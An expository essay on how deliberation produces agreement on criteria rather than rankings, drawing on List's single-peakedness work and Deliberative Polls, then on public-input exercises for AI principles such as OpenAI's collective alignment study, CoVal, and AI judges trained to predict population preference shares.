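Discussion might lead people to agree on what a decision is about without leading them to agree on the decision. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, distinguishes between a *substantive consensus*, where everyone ranks the options the same way, and a *meta-consensus*, where they agree on the dimension along which they differ. People choosing between sources of electricity, for example, may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They can then agree that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between, but still prefer different sources.

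In that case, their rankings should be what social choice theorists call *single-peaked*. The options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. With coal, gas and wind in that order, some people will rank coal first and others wind, but nobody will rank gas last.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues looked for this pattern in nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups, and questions experts. Participants ranked the options before and after deliberating on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

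The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. They also calculated an index of agreement about the best option, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants share a first choice.

| | Average change after deliberation |
|---|---|
| Share of rankings that fit a common line | +0.101 |
| Share that fit, better-informed participants | +0.147 |
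| Share that fit, less-informed participants | +0.052 |
| Agreement on the first choice | −0.046 |

Agreement on the first choice rose for only four of the 13 issues. The discussions changed people's minds, since the option that would beat every other in a majority vote changed for eight issues. But on average, participants came to disagree slightly more about the best option, while their rankings became easier to place on a common line. This gain in common structure was largest for issues that had received little public attention, and there was no gain on average for the three most prominent issues.

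The results are consistent with the idea that deliberation produces agreement on criteria more readily than on weights, but the measure is indirect. People could also produce rankings that fit one line by copying the views of political leaders. And evaluators who share the same criteria and scores can still produce rankings that don't fit one line. Suppose three responses score (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9) for accuracy and clarity. An evaluator who cares mostly about accuracy ranks the third response last, one who cares mostly about clarity ranks the first response last, and one with nearly equal weights ranks the second response last, so no line fits all three rankings.

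A common line makes voting work better, though it doesn't reconcile the participants. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked along it and the number of voters is odd, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite option beats all the others. Critics object that many issues involve more than one dimension. In reply, List says that weaker patterns are enough to prevent cycles, though he leaves open whether deliberation would have the same effect on other issues or in a whole electorate.

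### Public input on AI principles

AI developers have also asked the public what their models should do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of at least five prompts about sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses using the company's Model Spec. On average, the participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

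OpenAI turned some of these gaps into changes to the Model Spec and deferred or rejected others. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with each other for later research. It was also less willing to change the instructions that have the most authority in the Model Spec.

The exercise therefore revised the list of principles more than it settled priorities among them. The participants' rankings must have reflected some priorities, since each response had several strengths and weaknesses. But OpenAI acknowledges that people judged differences without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could support allowing erotica without considering children's safety. The 80% figure also depends on the model that applied the Model Spec, and AI judges given the same document often reach different verdicts about what complies with it.

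A follow-up using the same participants, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring weights. After ranking the responses, participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. Positive ratings marked things the model should do, negative ratings marked things it should avoid, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add their own criteria. Since a response either meets a criterion or doesn't, the ratings can serve as weights without the usual problem of differing scales.

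The full collection has about 15 criteria per prompt, and some of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both criteria had positive average ratings.

The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that were compatible with each other. For the polygyny question, it leaves out both criteria about religion and asks for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. Each criterion in the short version counts equally towards a response's score, whatever its original weight.

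They tested both versions on new responses with 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. With both the full and the short version, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. A shared list can therefore describe a group's overall preferences fairly well while often being wrong about individual members. Hitzig and colleagues write that some participants' criteria and weights are irreconcilable, and that any single score is then a compromise. They suggest reporting how the results change under different weights.

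Developers could also report the disagreement directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to estimate what share of a population would prefer each of two responses, instead of naming one winner. The training reduced one judge's average squared error from 0.126 to 0.076. The population's votes came from another AI model playing randomly chosen characters, so the result doesn't show that the judge can predict how real people would divide. If it could, a hospital choosing between two leaflets would learn what share of patients prefer each one, but would still have to decide whether to print the more popular or the more accurate leaflet.
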